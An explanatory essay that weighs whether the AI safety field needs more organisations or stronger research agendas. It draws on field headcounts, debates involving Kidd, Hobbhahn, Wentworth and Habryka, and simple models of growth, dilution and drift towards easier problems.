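# Whether AI safety needs more organisations or stronger research agendas

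## What the dispute is about and how large the field is

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing severe harm, including the loss of human control over AI. Technical researchers test AI models for dangerous behaviour, study their internal workings, and look for training methods that make them more reliable. The rest of the field works on governance, forecasting and advocacy. People in AI safety work at charities, universities, government institutes and AI companies.

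The AI safety field is small and growing, and the people who fund and staff it disagree about what it lacks. Ryan Kidd of the training programme MATS argues in *AI safety undervalues founders* that the field gives too little status to people who start organisations, and that this slows its growth. Kidd is a founder himself and declares a conflict of interest. Others think the field is short of research agendas, because more staff achieve little if their work is misdirected. The two camps often misunderstand each other, partly because they use overlapping terms.

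### Organisations, agendas and capacity

An organisation here means a body with its own leadership and budget that employs people to do or support AI safety work. This excludes professors' groups inside universities and safety teams inside companies, although counts of the field tend to combine all three.

A research agenda is a stated problem, a reason why solving it would reduce risk, and a line of work that several people could follow for a year or more. "Make language models safer" does not meet this definition. One agenda that does is to find out whether a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity can detect when the model is lying, because developers could then catch deception before release.

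Capacity is the amount of work the field can do at once. It depends on staff, supervisors, money, computing power and management.

An organisation can exist without its own research agenda, as MATS does. It pairs early-career researchers with experienced mentors for a research phase that lasted ten weeks in 2024. MATS's yams (a forum username), Jones and colleagues describe it as essentially a mentorship programme, whose most valuable work happens between researcher and mentor. The mentors provide the research directions, while MATS handles selection and provides the money and setting.

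Research agendas spread across organisations. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Methodology*, which explains how a yearly survey of the field sorts its material, divides the work of the twelve months to November 2025 into about 70 agendas and calls their relation to papers and organisations "messy many-to-many". At one extreme is Anthropic's work on circuits, which tries to trace the computations inside a model and which the reviewers consider very coherent. At the other is "iterative alignment", the broad effort to improve models' behaviour step by step, which they call enormous and leaderless. The review's *Pragmatic interpretability* falls in between. Researchers on that agenda apply light tools for reading and steering a model's internal activity to concrete safety problems, without trying to reverse-engineer the whole model. The names listed under it include Dario Amodei, who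 runs Anthropic, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, and the philosopher David Chalmers, so it does not belong to any one organisation. The reviewers group work into an agenda if it has similar methods, similar aims or just a recognisable circle of collaborators, so some of their 70 would probably fail the stricter definition above.

The field's capacity can grow without new organisations when existing ones hire. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that treats AI as the most pressing problem facing society, reached 50 primary staff early in 2026, according to its *Half-year update* (2026).

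How much a new hire adds depends on what kind of worker the hire is. From 31 anonymous interviews with researchers, funders and organisation leaders in the winter and spring of 2024, yams and colleagues drew three types, and the names have stuck:

- Connectors open new lines of research. They link theory to experiment and choose between agendas on the strength of their own models of the problem. Paul Christiano and Buck Shlegeris are among the examples.
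- Iterators run experiments quickly and well, mostly within existing lines. Ethan Perez is the main example. Many of them acquire research taste along the way, meaning the ability to tell, before the results are in, which questions and experiments are worth the effort.
- Amplifiers know enough to do research but contribute most by managing people and projects, and by communicating.

Most small organisations in the interviews had formed around one Connector, who wanted a team to pursue an idea. They wanted Iterators and had little need for another Connector. As they approached twenty staff, they began to need Amplifiers badly.

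Weak demand for Connectors is poor evidence that the field has enough new ideas. An organisation built on one person's agenda will rarely hire somebody to replace that agenda, whether or not it is any good, so its vacancies are a poor guide to the worth of agendas that no organisation yet pursues. The interviews also concern hiring by existing employers. A co-author of the MATS report, *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, told a reader that it deliberately said little about what founding new organisations would require. MATS held another 23 interviews in late 2025 and describes the result as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study.

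### What "needs more organisations" could mean

Someone who holds that AI safety needs more organisations may have any of three claims in mind:

1. A good world would contain more AI safety organisations than ours does.
2. If many new ones start, the world is better for it.
3. Helping new ones to start makes the world better.

The claim that AI safety needs more organisations can mean that adding organisations would help, or that a good world would have more of them. A funder can act only on the first claim. People often argue for it by pointing out that the field is tiny compared with the problem, but that supports, at most, the second claim.

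Even if a good world would have more organisations than ours, founding new ones would not necessarily improve ours, because the good world differs in other ways too. It presumably has more experienced research leaders, more agendas worth staffing and more long-term funding, and its many organisations are partly a result of those things. New organisations tend to form where jobs, skills and funding already exist, so by default they add to well-covered topics, and they seldom change direction later. They also draw on a limited pool of founders and staff. The people who build a mediocre organisation this year might have built an excellent one more slowly, or strengthened an existing team. The effects of organisations may differ by a factor of a hundred, and some do harm.

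Even if new organisations do, on the whole, make things better, an incubator (a programme that helps people start an organisation or a research agenda, with money, advice or introductions) may not. Some of the founders it helps would have started anyway, so it adds only the organisations that would not have started without it, and these may not resemble the average. If help makes every kind of organisation somewhat easier to found, the easy kinds will still come first, and the difficult ones, which may matter most, will remain difficult. Incubators also have to choose whom to help, and because progress on the most important questions gives little feedback, they rely on proxies. This gives proposals that are easy to explain an advantage over ones that are right but harder to explain. Any benefit also has to be weighed against the staff time and money the incubator uses.

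An incubator could also do a lot of good without increasing the number of organisations, by giving better advice to founders who would have started anyway. So evidence that the field does not need more organisations would not settle whether incubators are worth funding.

Similarly, even if a good world would have better research agendas, it doesn't follow that paying more people to write agendas would produce better ones.

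A funder therefore needs to know the marginal value of one more organisation, researcher or dollar, given everything the field already has. Michael Dickens wrote a survey of AI projects for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. The survey's summary describes the task as finding "where the next dollar or FTE most reduces risk". (An FTE, or full-time equivalent, is one person's full working time, or the same time shared among several people.) Dickens concentrated on policy advocacy chiefly because it receives far less money than technical research, so an extra dollar there should achieve more. He did not argue that advocacy matters more in total, and somebody who thought both fields equally important could accept his reasoning.

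A crude model helps show what is at stake. Let the field's useful output be V = C × q, where C is capacity and q is the average worth of a unit of work, which depends largely on its direction. Raising either C or q by 10 per cent raises V by 10 per cent, so the dispute is about which is easier to raise. But if the field takes in people faster than it can select and train them, q falls as C rises, an effect called dilution. If capacity grows by 20 per cent and average worth drops by 10 per cent, V changes by a factor of 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08, so the field gets 8 per cent more useful output for 20 per cent more work. Better agendas can have the opposite effect and make each new hire more valuable. The model is limited, above all because no one can measure q with any confidence, but it shows why a person can want more organisations and still care a great deal about which ones.

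### How many organisations and people there are

The most detailed recent headcount is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* by Stephen McAleese, a software engineer (McAleese, 2025). He listed every technical and non-technical safety organisation he could find, with its founding date and estimated number of staff. He revised the figures after publication, and the original numbers are in brackets.

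| | Technical | Non-technical |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 67 (68) | 49 (45) |
| Full-time equivalents | 604 (620) | 500 (489) |
| Average size, in people | 9 (9) | 10 (11) |
| Yearly growth in organisations | 24% | about 30% |
| Yearly growth in staff | 21% | about 30% |

At the technical growth rates, the number of organisations doubles in a little over three years and the number of staff in about three and a half. The non-technical rate is less reliable because McAleese fitted a straight line to that series, and a straight line has no constant percentage growth. In 2022 he estimated the whole field at about 400 people, and Hilton (2023), writing for 80,000 Hours, reached the same figure in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* The 2025 total is about 1,100.

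More than half of the technical entries in the first version's table have five people or fewer, below the average of nine. Five entries (the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the evaluation organisation METR, Google DeepMind and the interpretability company Goodfire) account for 180 people, close to 30 per cent of the total. About twenty of the 67 technical entries are university groups, company teams or single researchers, so the number of independent technical organisations in the strict sense is closer to 45.

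McAleese found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then visited their sites. He estimated staff numbers from team pages, LinkedIn and published work, and calls the final number for each organisation an "intuitive guess". This is a reasonable way to get a first estimate, but it leaves some counts too high and others too low. Apart Research appeared twice in the first version. The non-technical table listed 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a researcher there thought that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant.

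The growth rates have a more serious problem, because McAleese gave each organisation its present size in every year since its founding. Google DeepMind, for example, is counted as having 30 safety staff in 2010, the year it was founded. One reader who was active in 2015 remembered at most 30 people in the entire field, compared with about 50 in the model, and McAleese agreed that his number was too high. Because the early figures are inflated, staff growth was probably faster than 21 per cent. The method is even less suited to comparing new organisations with hiring, because it attributes all growth to founding. When METR takes on ten people, the method adds ten to every year since METR's founding in 2023, so staff totals can rise only when a new organisation opens. The series therefore cannot show how much of the field's growth came from founding and how much from hiring.

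Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety also puts the field's growth at around 20 per cent a year. This is weak confirmation, since McAleese co-wrote the review.

A list of organisations also misses people such as an academic who works full time on making language models robust but does not call it AI safety, or a researcher who splits the week between safety and ordinary benchmarks. This group may be large, since only about one in six of the safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences in 2026 had a traceable link to a dedicated safety organisation or funder. One commenter on the post noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years keep going up as he discovers people who were already in the field, and inferred that the present count might be too low by 50 to 100 per cent, which would mean 900 to 1,200 technical staff. The inference is a bit shaky, because part of the upward revision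 came from the change of method just described and not from new discoveries. But the field is surely larger than McAleese's total, which is best read as the number of people at known AI safety organisations.

Some readers compared the total with the number of people working on other causes. The UK alone had about 690,900 full-time equivalents in green jobs in 2023. McAleese replied that the result depends on the comparison chosen, since the Apollo programme took about 400,000 people while Newton worked out the law of gravitation alone. These comparisons don't show how much the next safety researcher would add.

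The company figures are the least certain. McAleese's first table lists 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. He counted teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability, and accepts that he may have missed many people who do this work part time. One reader thought Google DeepMind's team already had more than 40 people.

No full recount for 2026 seems to have appeared, but *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a Bloomberg Opinion column published in Mint in March 2026, gives a partial one for the companies. The business-intelligence firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, and identified 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Anthropic had 119 of them, three times McAleese's figure.

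Most of that gap could come from Glass.ai's broad count rather than from growth. Glass.ai included security work, temporary fellows, people who report software flaws for a reward, and staff who try to keep chatbots from damaging users' mental health. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind nevertheless told the columnist that the estimates were too low, and declined to supply their own. Replacing McAleese's 85 with Glass.ai's 373 raises the estimate of the technical field from about 600 people to about 890, without any new organisations or job changes.

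## The case that better research agendas matter more

In the crude model V = C × q, hiring raises C. People who put agendas first think that q varies enormously between lines of work and that much of the field sits near the bottom, so more hiring mostly buys more work of little use. They have made the argument piecemeal, in essays and comment threads, and few of them would accept every part of it. Assembled, it runs:

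1. The value of a researcher's work depends mainly on its direction.
2. Good directions are scarce, and adding staff does not produce them.
3. People without a strong agenda drift towards easier problems that matter less.
4. Non-profits get no market feedback, so weak agendas survive on funders' approval and prestige.
5. Therefore, improving agendas does more good than adding organisations.

### How much depends on direction

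A safety researcher can do excellent work on a question whose answer changes nothing, and some critics think this is true of evaluations. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that tests for dangerous abilities matter only if the law stops companies from deploying dangerous models. The essay reports no known case of a company having to act on a result. If that is right, more testers would achieve little without such a law.

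The criticism goes too far. The essay quotes the UK's AI Security Institute on its approach, but the institute also tests models to inform policymakers, who would presumably want evidence before banning anything. Still, on either view, a test's value depends heavily on what other people do with the result, and the tester's skill has little effect on that.

Direction can also decide whether work does good or harm. One commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* spent much of 2018 to 2020 helping the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment organisations, recruit at workshops. The commenter's most obvious effect on any participant was that one quit an unrelated job to work on making OpenAI's models more capable. The commenter still guessed that the workshops did more good than harm. Kidd estimates that only about 2 per cent of MATS alumni do capabilities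 work at the leading AI companies.

How much of the difference between researchers comes from direction? Suppose the value of a researcher's work is v = d × s, where d is the worth of the direction and s is the skill and effort that goes into it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the spread in value then splits into three parts:

Var(ln v) = Var(ln d) + Var(ln s) + 2 Cov(ln d, ln s)

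If good research directions are worth a hundred times as much as typical ones, while good researchers get only five times as much done as typical ones, the choice of direction matters more than skill. If the numbers are reversed, skill matters more. The two may also be correlated. If able researchers tend to pick better problems, recruiting them is also a way to get better directions, which would narrow the disagreement between those who favour more organisations and those who favour better agendas.

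Nobody can measure d, so people can reach opposite verdicts on the same researchers. Kidd reports that MATS accepted 33 per cent of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3 per cent in summer 2025, and that mentors' ratings, coding scores and job placements have all improved. Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, replied that the median participant had got worse over the last few cohorts, because many could no longer explain why AI might threaten human survival. Kidd thinks Habryka exaggerates, but agrees that more and more mentors look mainly for skill at carrying out research, which he considers a strength. They could both be right, because Kidd's measures mostly track s, while Habryka cares about d.

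The critics also disagree about which directions are good, which is a difficulty for anyone who thinks direction decides almost everything. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024) that most of the field avoids the hard core of the problem. He places his hopes in people with roughly the ability of a postdoctoral physicist, many of them theorists. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argues nearly the opposite. It expresses doubt that Paul Christiano's mathematical work on "heuristic arguments" will align anything, because progress in deep learning has come from experiments and crude tricks, and it expects alignment to come the same way.

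A funder who followed either critic might well drop the other's favourite work. The more directions differ in value, the more is lost by picking the wrong one. So someone who accepts that direction matters most, and that experts disagree about directions, has good reason to fund several at once. Pursuing several directions takes people and probably more than one employer.

### Whether good directions are scarce

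An older complaint, from when the field was much smaller, is that research groups were multiplying while almost every agenda they pursued was at least five years old. On its face, this is what one would expect if adding staff did not produce new directions, but the count depends on what qualifies as new. That count included eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it actually knows, under earlier work on supervising models. Someone who counted ELK separately would have found more novelty. The Shallow Review doesn't settle the question either, because it groups agendas loosely.

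Even if the complaint was accurate, its implications depend on the cause. Perhaps the first people in the field were unusually talented and later arrivals can't match them, which would support the agendas-first view. Perhaps newcomers are too modest to back their own ideas against those of established figures. Or perhaps early researchers invented agendas because there were none to join, and later ones joined existing agendas because that was easier. If either of the last two explanations is right, the field may contain plenty of people who could develop new directions but have never had a reason to. Adding staff to existing teams would not change that, but a group with explicit permission to try something else might.

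A commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* warned against founding organisations for its own sake. The commenter argued that people who want to do standard interpretability can join Goodfire and people who want to do evaluations can join METR, so a founder should look for a problem that everyone else is neglecting rather than start "the 5th evals company". Kidd had advised founders to circulate a pitch, apply to incubators, answer funders' calls for proposals and talk to investors. The commenter objected that these methods all collect ideas other people already have, so they will not reveal a problem that is neglected because nobody sees it.

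Kidd answered that there are only three or four decent-sized evaluation organisations to examine large models that keep changing. He sees room for specialists in biological risk, cyberattacks, manipulation of people and other areas, and he would not mind if the field had twice as many groups like METR. He also thinks that criticism of a pitch helps reveal blind spots, and that many funders have a list of things they want built. Kidd and the commenter disagree less than it seems, because the commenter also values new types of evaluation, such as Andon Labs' test of whether a model can run a vending business. Kidd makes a good case for more evaluation work, but he gives less reason to think that a fifth organisation would do it better than a larger METR.

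His broader reply to the shortage of ideas is that several existing agendas can absorb people and put them to good use. His examples include:

- AI control, which tries to prevent harm from a model even if it is untrustworthy;
- scalable oversight, which develops ways to supervise models on tasks too hard for people to check directly;
- unlearning, which removes dangerous knowledge from a trained model;
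- mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a model's internal workings.

This shows that new staff would have something to do, but the dispute is over whether the work is worth doing. Wentworth's example of easy work that helps nobody is debate, a form of scalable oversight in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge.

Kidd's better reply is that if ideas are the bottleneck, the field should make many attempts to find them. He suggests prizes, contests, and "agenda incubators" such as Refine, or the residency run by the research organisations PIBBSS and Iliad. If each attempt has a chance p of producing a good agenda, n independent attempts produce at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 5 per cent and twenty attempts, that is about 64 per cent.

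Real attempts are not independent, though. Twenty groups that read the same posts and pitch to the same funder may amount to five or six independent ones. A commenter called Cleo also pointed out that a start-up investor can lose no more than the stake, whereas a safety organisation can do unlimited harm, so a collection of risky bets may not come out ahead overall. Kidd thinks serious harm is hard to cause unless someone starts a new frontier AI company or a toxic advocacy group. He is probably right about a handful of people exploring a research idea.

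But Kidd makes a concession by supporting prizes for ideas and residencies for developing them, because both are spending on agendas. If ideas are scarce, he and his critics would fund many of the same things.

Another answer, from people who start organisations, is that agendas grow out of practice. Someone who has never led research might make many mistakes in the first year and still learn to run an agenda for three to ten people. A new group can also start without any idea of its own, by replicating or extending published results or taking on projects that an established organisation has no time for. Waiting for founders who already have a great agenda could take a long time, because the large AI companies hire most of the people who have one.

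Kidd offers one example of how quickly people can grow into leadership. When he first approached a researcher called Neel about mentoring at MATS, Neel had few papers and little mentoring experience. Kidd now considers him one of the most impactful mentors and researchers in the field. But Kidd chose this example after it succeeded, so it is weak evidence of how often inexperienced people develop this well. Neel himself advises people to get experience in the field before they found anything. He thinks most attempts to start interpretability organisations are doomed, and he struggled to name a successful organisation without at least one highly experienced co-founder. When somebody raised Apollo Research as a possible exception, the reply named an early chief operating officer, but another commenter could not see how that person's experience related to AI safety.

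### A group that starts with borrowed work

A hypothetical case shows the limits of the claim about scarcity. Five early-career researchers get funding without an agenda of their own. They spend six months replicating a published classifier that detects lying from a model's internal activity. It works on the original model but fails on two others. They spend another eight months investigating and find that the classifier had learned to recognise a writing style that often accompanies lies. By the end of the second year, they have developed a research agenda around how to tell whether a detector tracks deception or something merely correlated with it. Developers would need the answer before relying on such a detector, and two other teams take up the question.

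If "adding staff does not produce good directions" means that it never does, this case is a counterexample. A defender might credit one person with good research taste, who would have found the same problem anywhere. That defence works only if the person would have had a job elsewhere. If they would otherwise have left the field, they found the problem only because the group gave them a job.

A second defence is that such cases are rare. This is reasonable, but it makes the dispute about rates rather than principle. Twenty groups of five people working for two years use 200 person-years. If one group finds a good agenda, that agenda takes 200 person-years, minus whatever the replications were worth. If four groups do, each agenda takes 50. To judge whether that is a good use of money, one would need to know what the same money would achieve if spent on experienced researchers, prizes or residencies.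 No reliable figures seem to exist for any of these.

The argument I find hardest to answer on the group's behalf is that its new agenda lies close to the old one, which a list of successes wouldn't show. People who start with borrowed work tend to notice problems in that work, so if the whole area is a distraction, their new questions will be part of it. The example shows that ordinary staff can produce new agendas, but someone like Wentworth wants a different kind of agenda.

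The terms of the funding also matter. In the example, the surprising result leads to nothing if the money stops after twelve months or the funder insists on a paper by then. One MATS mentor in the thread under *AI safety undervalues founders* recalled a three-month internship in 2017 that consisted mostly of sitting and thinking about AI safety. It produced some blog posts and nothing that would impress an employer, but the mentor believes it led to deeper thinking later. Scholars' careers now depend on visible projects, so the mentor has started selecting people who would be happy to spend the whole period thinking. One applicant who wanted this said that mentors who offered it had been very hard to find.

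### Drift towards easier problems

Wentworth calls the drift "streetlighting", after the joke about the drunk who looks for his keys under a street lamp because the light is better there. *The Field of AI Alignment* explains it mainly by selection. In its example, Alice and Bob are new researchers, each with a few months of funding. Alice works on ELK, comes to understand why it is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate and gets some small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him, even though nobody can easily measure whether his work makes human survival more likely.

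A hypothetical example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 100 people start on hard problems and 100 on easy ones, and each year 60 per cent of those on hard problems and 20 per cent of those on easy ones give up. After three years, about 6 people are left on hard problems and 51 on easy ones. Nearly 90 per cent of those remaining work on easy problems, although nobody has switched from a hard problem to an easy one.

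Wentworth thinks something similar happens when companies choose between theories. A chief executive who wants to race towards advanced AI and also needs a safety strategy will prefer the thinker whose views leave some room for racing. The company may then adopt a version of those views that is even friendlier to racing than the thinker's own.

Wentworth also describes how individual researchers turn away from hard problems, which he calls flinching away. In his example, Carol studies ELK and realises that a model might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, making their feedback worthless. She briefly wonders whether one could do without that feedback, sees no way to begin, and turns back to something easier. She may justify this afterwards by saying that a simplified version is still useful progress, or that near-term AI systems will solve the rest. Most often, he thinks, she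 never asks whether the easier work helps, because the people around her behave as if it does.

Wentworth blames recruitment. Many newcomers arrive through university effective altruism clubs, and he thinks typical science and engineering undergraduates lack the background to start making progress on the core problems. He would recruit people with the skills of a physics postdoc and let them form a community mostly separate from the existing field.

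The evidence for all this has a large gap. *The Field of AI Alignment* assumes that most of the field is streetlighting and refers doubters to other posts for the arguments, so it explains a trend without showing that the trend exists. Wentworth also grants that, under his selection model, the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. His claim about flinching is even harder to test, because he treats any reason a researcher gives for doing easier work as a probable rationalisation, which leaves no way to tell a researcher with a good reason from one who is flinching.

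A critical reviewer of the post argued that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible, because people should work where they can make progress. The reviewer also said that Wentworth was wrong about checkable facts, such as the technical background of MATS scholars, and cited a remark by Leo Gao that in many fields most work is poor and a few people do good work anyway. If a few people produce most of the value, then as the field grows, the number working on hard problems matters more than their share of the field. Kidd believes that the share of Connectors in MATS cohorts has fallen while their number has generally risen, which would look like decline if judged by share but progress if judged by number.

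A second reviewer had a higher opinion of the post and found the flinching model and the criticism of recruitment insightful. But this reviewer doubted that researchers must confront the central problem directly, since those with well-developed taste can do great work by following their curiosity.

MIRI's history may also explain part of the drift. MIRI pioneered "agent foundations", theoretical research that a commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* considers essential to any serious approach to alignment. According to the commenter, when MIRI in effect declared defeat, many people concluded that every similar approach was doomed. If so, a new organisation with a credible theoretical agenda might reverse some of the drift.

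In the thread under *AI safety undervalues founders*, a commenter called Jeremy applied the worry to founders. He thinks it is very hard to keep other people working on the right problem without their "slipping off" to an easier and useless one, so it is easy to overestimate how much a founder can multiply effort. He accused MATS of dropping nearly all its mentors who worked on real technical problems. Kidd replied that this referred to two people, and that the decision was difficult and informed by an expert committee. Jeremy later called his own comment low-effort and said MATS was the best-run organisation he had encountered, but he kept his view of founders. The MATS mentor who had praised time to think saw something similar at a recent poster session, where most projects looked shallow. This impression came from a quick look at three-month projects, so it deserves only modest weight.

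Habryka fears a more commercial kind of drift. He expects that young people urged to found something "in AI safety" will often end up selling reinforcement-learning environments to AI companies. In these practice tasks a model earns rewards, and developers can use them to make models more capable. Kidd knew of two such companies with roots in AI safety, compared with about 150 organisations that promote safety. Habryka replied that the business had only recently become profitable. Another commenter thought that safety-related environments do some good, for example by training models to lie less, which would make dangerous lies easier to spot. Whether this work counts as drift therefore depends on which research directions people think improve safety.

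Even if Wentworth's selection model is right, new organisations would not necessarily make things worse. In the invented numbers, patient funding that cut the yearly loss of people from hard problems from 60 to 30 per cent would leave 34 people on them after three years instead of 6. An organisation can offer jobs with that kind of funding more easily than a series of short grants can. Wentworth's separate community would also need venues and probably employers of its own.

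### Who tells an organisation that its agenda is weak

An ordinary start-up with a bad product eventually runs out of customers. A commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* argued that AI safety non-profits instead get their feedback from funders, AI companies and the San Francisco Bay Area's prestige hierarchy. These sources are connected. The companies have great influence over prestige because they employ many of the most admired safety researchers. Anyone who wants to grow a large non-profit needs the support of Open Philanthropy, a major funder whose outlook the commenter considers close to Anthropic's.

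The commenter therefore expects founders who mainly want to build something large to choose work that AI companies and Open Philanthropy already approve of. The commenter has more hope for "reluctant founders", researchers who start a team because they see work that needs doing and cannot do it alone.

The way the field publishes research may add to the problem. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a community in which young researchers can train, find funding and publish their own results without leaving it. This lets them keep up with new models, which is rarely possible in academic journals. It also means the people who judge an agenda often share its assumptions.

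Even without a market, research gets some feedback when experiments fail or other teams find mistakes. But this feedback is much better at catching false results than unimportant questions, so Bob's debate experiments could replicate and still be useless.

Kidd accepts that the field can concentrate too much on its most prominent agendas. MATS tries to counter this by choosing some mentors for diversity, putting people with divergent views on its selection committee and requiring them to declare conflicts of interest. He expects the problem to shrink as the field grows and becomes more varied. That seems plausible if the new people bring different assumptions and answer to different people. If they all apply to the same funder, growth could just as well make the favoured agendas more dominant. Jeremy objects that deferring to a committee does not excuse a programme from judging research priorities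 for itself, and Kidd concedes that any choice of committee brings some bias.

Kidd also hopes that venture capital will help founders find good interpretability research through trial and error. A commenter replied that it would encourage ideas that sound good to investors but do little for safety. The commenter has the stronger argument. A market shows what customers will pay for, but most of the people whom safe AI would protect, including some not yet born, are not customers of a safety start-up. The market would therefore weed out weak businesses, but not necessarily weak research agendas.

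The lack of feedback is at least as much of a problem for the agendas-first side. Someone has to decide which agendas are better before anyone can fund them, and it is likely to be the same funder, with the same advisers, who now decides which organisations to support. If they cannot tell a weak agenda from a strong one when a new organisation proposes it, they will not do better when an established professor does.

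### Whether the conclusion follows

Even if every premise is true, the conclusion also requires a way to improve agendas that does more good than a new organisation would with the same resources. Among the critics, Wentworth wants different recruits, and the MATS mentor gives scholars time to think. Habryka wants prospective founders to develop their views by writing in public or working under someone who has done so. None of these suggestions comes with an estimate of how many good agendas it would produce.

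The critics in Kidd's thread object to people who decide to start an organisation first and look for a direction afterwards, not to founding itself. Habryka thinks many more people should found organisations. Neel would be very excited to see more good founders, and the commenter who warned against a fifth evaluations company thinks the field badly undervalues building things. Kidd agrees that strong researchers should lead research start-ups. He disagrees with the critics mostly about advocacy, training and product organisations, where he thinks founders may be able to learn on the job. The critics reply that an advocate who does not understand the arguments may advocate the wrong thing.

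So the premises support a narrower conclusion than the one on the list. A research organisation that has neither a good direction nor the judgement to find one is a poor use of scarce people. This is a reason to be selective about new organisations, and it applies equally to large existing teams that hire for weak agendas.

### What evidence would count

The most useful evidence would be a study of how successful agendas began. If nearly all the agendas that outsiders later adopted came from people who had the idea before they had an organisation, that would support putting agendas first. If a fair number came from groups that started with replications or borrowed projects, that would weaken the claim that staff do not produce research directions. The study would have to include groups that never produced a successful agenda, because a success rate cannot be calculated from successes alone.

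Measuring drift away from hard problems requires tracking people over time. Kidd suggested following the alumni of several training programmes and comparing their results. One of the programmes, SPAR, accepted about 300 people in its latest round, roughly three times as many as MATS, and Kidd would bet that the average research impact of SPAR participants is much lower. A good study would also record what participants worked on, when they changed topic and why. If people leave hard problems because their money runs out, longer funding could keep them there, but if they leave while they still have funding because they see no way forward, the case for putting agendas first is stronger.

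Research directions are harder to judge, since a panel of Wentworth's allies and a panel of machine-learning engineers would probably grade the same work differently. One partial remedy is to have researchers from several schools of thought write down in advance what result would change their minds about an agenda, then check the results later.

As a simpler test, Habryka offered Kidd a bet on how well a set of new organisations would have done after five years, with a small panel of trusted outsiders as judges. The set included Goodfire and the research non-profit Transluce, both of which the incubator Halcyon Futures had helped to launch. The result would give some evidence of which man is the better judge of organisations, but not of what their staff would have done otherwise. Habryka's forecast about reinforcement-learning environments can be checked sooner. In November 2025 he offered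 to bet that many more companies of this kind would appear within one to two years, so it should be clear by the end of 2027 whether he was right.

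## The case for founding more organisations

Many people who want to work on AI safety cannot find a job in it. In September 2023 Marius Hobbhahn, in *There should be more AI safety orgs*, argued that the field should start new organisations to employ them. Hobbhahn had recently founded one himself, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and he warned readers that he was biased. His argument has four premises:

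1. Far more people could contribute to AI safety than there are posts.
2. Existing organisations do not grow fast enough to hire them.
3. A new organisation that fails costs little, because most of its staff would otherwise have contributed nothing.
4. The problem needs a much larger field soon.

Hobbhahn thinks people should normally join an existing team, learn from it and help it grow rather than found a new organisation. His argument for founding more organisations is mostly about people without safety jobs, and even now he advises nearly everyone who already has one to stay in it.

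### How many people are waiting for a post

Hobbhahn guessed that there are 2 to 20 times as many available people as jobs. The low figure covers people who could do useful work within a month of starting, and the high figure adds those who would need up to six months and decent mentorship. He estimated that 100 to 500 people work on alignment full-time, so his guess implies between 200 and 10,000 available people.

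He based it on Apollo's first hiring round, on talks with other employers, and on watching AI companies and training programmes turn away people he thought somebody should hire. He had no solid method and kept the details confidential. Other guesses are even rougher. Yanni, in *Why isn't there a Charity Entrepreneurship program for AI*, supposed that there might be one job for every hundred talented people.

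*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on hiring in the field, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. McAleese's staff numbers and growth rates imply about 280 new posts a year, including non-technical ones. That is roughly seven to nine fellows per new post, well inside Hobbhahn's range. The true ratio is probably lower, because some people complete several fellowships, others return to a university or a previous job, and McAleese's list misses some employers. Still, there seems to be a large surplus of junior researchers.

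It is less clear whether employers should want these candidates. Many fellowships accept under 3 per cent of applicants yet leave places unfilled, which suggests that the organisers would rather have an empty place than accept someone they doubt. Openings for generalists attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. One reader of Hobbhahn's post asked why some advertised salaries were so high if good candidates were so plentiful. The question is fair, though competition from technology companies may partly explain the salaries.

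Another reader, the sort of person Hobbhahn had in mind, had led a machine-learning team, spent a year and a half on alignment research alone, and been rejected by many safety organisations. The reader later added that the post had led to a good position. So at least one of these people needed an introduction more than a new organisation, and the field could make introductions with little effort. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests a shared database of strong candidates whom organisations have rejected.

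Hobbhahn also argued that at least half of MATS scholars should get a job immediately after the programme, which was far from happening in 2023. MATS now reports that 80 per cent of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety. That figure does not show whether they found work immediately, and MATS is more prestigious than most programmes. But the shortage of jobs looks less severe than he described, at least for MATS alumni.

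### How fast the field would have to grow

If alignment is about as hard as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme, the field must become roughly a thousand times larger. Hobbhahn puts the Manhattan Project at 130,000 people. A thousandfold increase by about 2040 means growing tenfold every five years. But Hobbhahn expected transformative AI by 2033 or earlier, and he wanted the first hundredfold growth within three to five years so that people would have time to build expertise and try research that takes longer to produce results. He therefore aimed for tenfold growth every two years.

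At a yearly growth rate g, tenfold growth takes ln 10 / ln(1 + g) years:

| Yearly growth | Where the rate comes from | Years to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | technical staff, McAleese | 12.1 |
| 24% | technical organisations, McAleese | 10.7 |
| 78% | needed for tenfold growth in four years | 4 |
| 216% | needed for tenfold growth in two years | 2 |

To grow tenfold in four years, the field would have to grow by a factor of 1.8 each year, or 3.2 to do it in two years. McAleese's totals for 2022 and 2025 imply growth of around 40 per cent a year, though part of that comes from a change in how he counted. Even at that rate, tenfold growth would take nearly seven years.

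Hobbhahn thought that a handful of existing organisations could manage tenfold growth in four years but probably not in two, so his case for new organisations, rather than bigger ones, depends heavily on his short timeline. The thousandfold target is also doubtful, since nobody knows whether alignment resembles the Apollo programme. But his argument does not depend on that target, only on the claim that the next several hundred people would do useful work in time to matter.

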